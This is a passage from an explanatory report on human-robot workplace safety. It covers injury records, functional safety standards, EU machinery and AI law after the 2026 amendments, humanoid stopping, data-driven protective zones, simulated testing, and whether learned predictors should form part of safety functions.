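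Even a modest change in people's habits could cancel the benefit. Suppose a reactive arm comes dangerously close to a person 100 times a year, and the person pulls back in time 90 times, leaving ten collisions. If a predictive planner halves the close approaches to 50, but the person now trusts the arm and pulls back in time in only 75 percent of them, there will be 12 or 13 collisions a year.

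## Are predictive models trusted with safety in real workplaces?

In working cells, engineers usually use a predictive model to help with planning but rely on simpler equipment to stop the robot. The experiments on predictive planning did not measure injuries. Accident records do include them, and most of the recorded deaths happened during maintenance, when predicting the person's next movement would have made little difference.

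### How robots injure people at work

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths involving robots in a national census of fatal work injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot-related accidents in the severe injury reports of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,076 claims, 85 percent of which involved a week or less off work.

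| Record | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots | Most common harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 | Getting caught in running machinery |
| Severe US injuries, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 | Finger amputations and fractures |
| Ohio claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 | Open wounds and bruises |

Of the 41 deaths, 24 involved maintenance. Where the record describes the job, the worker was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. Layne also cites earlier investigations of individual deaths. One worker was on top of a robot looking for tools when an injection moulding machine started its next cycle. Another was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed them.

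Both workers presumably thought the machine would stay still. A world model that tracked people's beliefs might have flagged the danger, but a padlock on the power switch would have removed it. For traditional robots, Layne recommends guards, a complete power shutdown and this kind of lockout.

Sanders and colleagues call for guards and for collision avoidance that detects individual extremities, because fixed robots often amputated fingers. Better detection has to come before prediction here, since a robot can't forecast the movement of a finger it hasn't detected.

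In 57 percent of the Ohio claims, an object hit the person, the person ran into an object, or equipment caught them. That is a generous upper limit on the share that better prediction could have prevented, because it includes people who bumped into robots that weren't moving. Nearly a third of the claims were for strains and falls. Suresh and colleagues classed 76 percent of all claims as "collaborative", but they used the label broadly, for jobs such as welding and material handling, and worked from descriptions of one to three sentences. More than half of those descriptions don't show whether the robot had a cage, so the label is weak evidence that an injury happened in a modern shared workspace.

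None of these studies could calculate injuries per hour spent near a robot. Ohio's claims fell by about half over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they had no reliable count of exposed workers. Totals also depend on what gets recorded. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in all of South Korea from 2009 to 2019, while Ohio alone averaged 54 claims a year.

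Most of the deaths seem to have involved traditional industrial robots, which normally work behind fences, so people get close to them mainly to repair them. If firms remove the fences, misjudged reaches could cause a larger share of accidents and maintenance a smaller one, so the old records don't rule out a future need for prediction.

### What engineers must show for a safety function

A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure could directly put someone in danger, such as the stop that a scanner triggers. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218:2025 follows the current editions of two general standards for such functions, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061. ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels, from a to e, which limit the rate of dangerous failures, meaning those that would leave the robot moving when it should stop. Most industrial robots need level d, which allows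 less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Engineers can calculate the dangerous failure rate of ordinary hardware from the known failure rates of its parts. Suppose a stop function has two channels, each of which fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and an hourly self-test stops the robot if either has failed. Both channels would fail independently within the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. If 2 percent of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a power surge, the combined rate rises to about one in five million hours, which still meets performance level d.

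The same calculation works badly for two neural networks trained on the same data, because they often make the same mistakes. If they shared half of their dangerous errors, the pair would fail once in 200,000 hours, five times as often as level d allows.

A network's failure rate also depends on where it is used. A relay wears out at a similar rate in most factories, but a network that misjudges welding gloves might fail every day in a factory where workers wear them and never fail elsewhere. Thumm and colleagues, for example, assumed that a person was rarely in the arm's way when they calculated the failure rate of their vision system.

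Engineers could try to measure the rate of dangerous failures directly. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below one per million hours, they would need about three million hours without such a failure. A thousand identical cells running continuously would take about four months to reach that total. If the developer then retrained the network, the engineers would have to start again or show that the old results still applied.

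The function also needs validation, which means checking that the finished system does what the application requires. Annex G of the 2025 edition is a table for checking compliance with each requirement. An engineer can test a light curtain by pushing a test rod through the beams and timing the stop, but no equivalent test exists for a forecast of human movement.

Designers usually put the predictor outside the safety function and let a separate monitor with the required performance level override it, as the shields described earlier do. The predictor then needs no performance level, as long as it can't change the monitor's limits.

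Standards bodies have begun to address learned components in safety functions. The 2024 technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469) classifies uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function, and AI techniques by how well existing safety standards can cover them. It offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't certify a predictor against it.

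### European law after the 2026 amendments

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must have an independent body assess any safety component with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning, rather than declaring it safe themselves.

It is debatable whether this covers a predictor that is trained in the laboratory and never changes after sale. On a narrow reading, a component evolves only if it keeps learning while in use. A frozen network is easier to assess because it stays the same after it passes the tests. But its behaviour still comes from training data rather than rules an assessor can read, so the reason for an outside check still applies.

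The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was due to add duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, removed machinery from the part of the Act that would have applied these duties directly. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim was to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments. It notes that the effect will depend on the text the Commission writes.

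Trade unions object to the change. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to brake when a colleague steps out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that safeguards for such cases are now unsettled until 2028, and that technical standards can't replace a legal duty.

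They are right about records, because investigators have to trace a failure before they can fix it. The complaint about limbo is weaker. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's duties for all products of this kind from August 2027 to August 2028, so machinery makers would have had to wait until then anyway. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply, and manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards once these exist. The greater risk is that the Commission's version will be weaker than the original.

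The 2026 regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant solely for performance or convenience doesn't count. In the assembly cell, a network that forecasts hand movements would probably not be a safety component if it were used only to avoid needless stops, but it would be one if the integrator used its forecasts to shorten the protective distance.

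That position is sensible as long as a separate monitor works. But a worker who stops watching the arm because it always goes around them is relying on the planner for safety, even if its provider did not intend that.

### Robots that can't simply switch off

Cutting the power stops a bolted-down arm but makes a standing humanoid fall over. A 60 kg robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor releases about 530 joules when it falls. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kg has only 5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s.

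A humanoid has to keep balancing while it stops, so its balance controller becomes part of the safety function. Developers often train these controllers by reinforcement learning, and the safety function then includes a learned component. If the robot stops by kneeling or sitting down, it also has to confirm that nobody is in the space below it.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 doesn't fill this gap, because it excludes applications on mobile platforms, according to Hartmann and colleagues. ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) reports that international standards for humanoids were still in development in December 2026, though humanoids are already being sold. The same article cites a projection of more than 50,000 humanoids shipped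 in 2026, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of about 82,000, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024.

The Italian company Generative Bionics is building a humanoid robot, Gene.01, with a skin that senses contact and nearby objects, and with safety controls independent of its AI. The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027, so there is no workplace evidence yet on how well these features protect people.

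Other robots can also cause harm by stopping at the wrong moment, as when an arm is holding up a car body. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define an approved way to end each action, then at random points withdraw the robot's permission to act and check that it ends the action that way. A predictive model could help choose how to end the action, for example by working out where the arm can put the car body down. A wrong choice could injure someone, so the model would then be part of the safety function.

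### Protective zones set from recorded movement

Data on how people move already influences some working robot cells. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, published by researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute in Stuttgart in November 2026, describes a camera unit that records where people walk and work over several shifts. Software replays these movements against several possible protective fields and counts how often each would have stopped the robot. It also distinguishes people working at the cell from people walking past.

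A large field lets the robot move fast, but more passers-by trigger it. A small one causes fewer stops, but the robot has to move more slowly so that it can halt in a shorter distance. The software picks the field that wastes the least time. Suppose a large field allows full speed but causes 40 ten-second stops an hour, losing 400 seconds. A smaller field causes 12 stops but makes the robot run a quarter slower, which loses another 200 seconds, for a total of 320. An even smaller field might cause only four stops but halve the speed, for a total loss of 440 seconds, so the software would pick the middle option.

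All the candidate fields satisfy the separation formula for a person walking at 1.6 m/s, so the recordings affect the choice among them but not the assumed walking speed. If more people started walking past the cell, the robot would stop more often but would still stop in time. A safety engineer also reviews the proposal and tests the new field before use.

In one of two factory cells, the software proposed cutting the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9 percent across the two cells. These results are encouraging because they come from real production, but they don't cover injuries or close approaches, and confidentiality agreements prevented the team from publishing the full data.

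The participating companies allowed the installation only because the camera unit was not part of the safety function. Even so, the team couldn't find any other test customers. Companies worried about data protection and were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test. In a survey of German integrators that the paper cites, 66 percent said safety data would help them assess risks, but only 32 percent thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation.

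### Testing robots on simulated people

Models of people can also help before a robot enters the workplace. SafeWorld, an American company that announced $12.2 million in funding in October 2026, sells software for testing robots on simulated people. It says customers can build scenarios from past accidents, safety standards and robot logs, run thousands of variations in which the people react realistically, and repeat the tests after every software update. The company reports early pilots with car makers, warehouse automation firms and medical device makers, but its announcement gives no test results.

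Simulation could greatly reduce testing, because it can skip the uneventful hours. Suppose a dangerous situation arises in a cell once every thousand hours. If the robot handled 3,000 independent simulated versions of it without a failure, engineers could be 95 percent confident that the robot fails in fewer than one in a thousand such situations. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one dangerous failure per million hours, which is the limit for level d. Showing this would take 3,000 short runs instead of three million hours of testing.

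The calculation holds only if the simulated situations are independent and represent real ones, but variations of one scenario are rarely independent. The simulated people also come from a model of human behaviour, which can be wrong in the same way as the robot's own model. If both models assume that people pull their hands back when an arm approaches, the robot can pass every simulated test and still hit someone who doesn't. Recordings of real near misses would be a useful check, but current injury reports are too brief to supply them, and Sanders and colleagues ask for more structured and detailed accounts.

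### Should a predictor carry a safety function?

The main reason to keep predictive models out of the safety function is that a robot can get much of their benefit by using them elsewhere, where wrong forecasts mostly just slow the work. Using them for safety would save more time, but some of the errors would injure people. The accident records don't justify that risk, since a large share of the deaths happened in situations where locking off the power would have worked better than prediction.

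The case for admitting learned components is that simple monitors also leave people unprotected. A scanner that meets performance level d can still miss a finger above the bench, because the level describes how reliably the scanner does its job, not whether that job covers every hazard. Cameras with learned vision are a practical way to detect individual hands. Excluding all learned components could therefore preserve a reliable system that does not protect against a common severe injury. Lost work matters too, as 75 percent of the integrators in the German survey said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve.

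This argument is much stronger for detecting people than for forecasting what they will do. A learned detector that can only add stops to an existing scanner's could protect fingers that nothing protects now, and if it missed a finger, the scanner would work as before. Engineers would still need to check that the extra stops were harmless and that workers didn't start to rely on them. Using a forecast to let the arm come closer requires far better evidence, because the person has less protection than before whenever the forecast is wrong.
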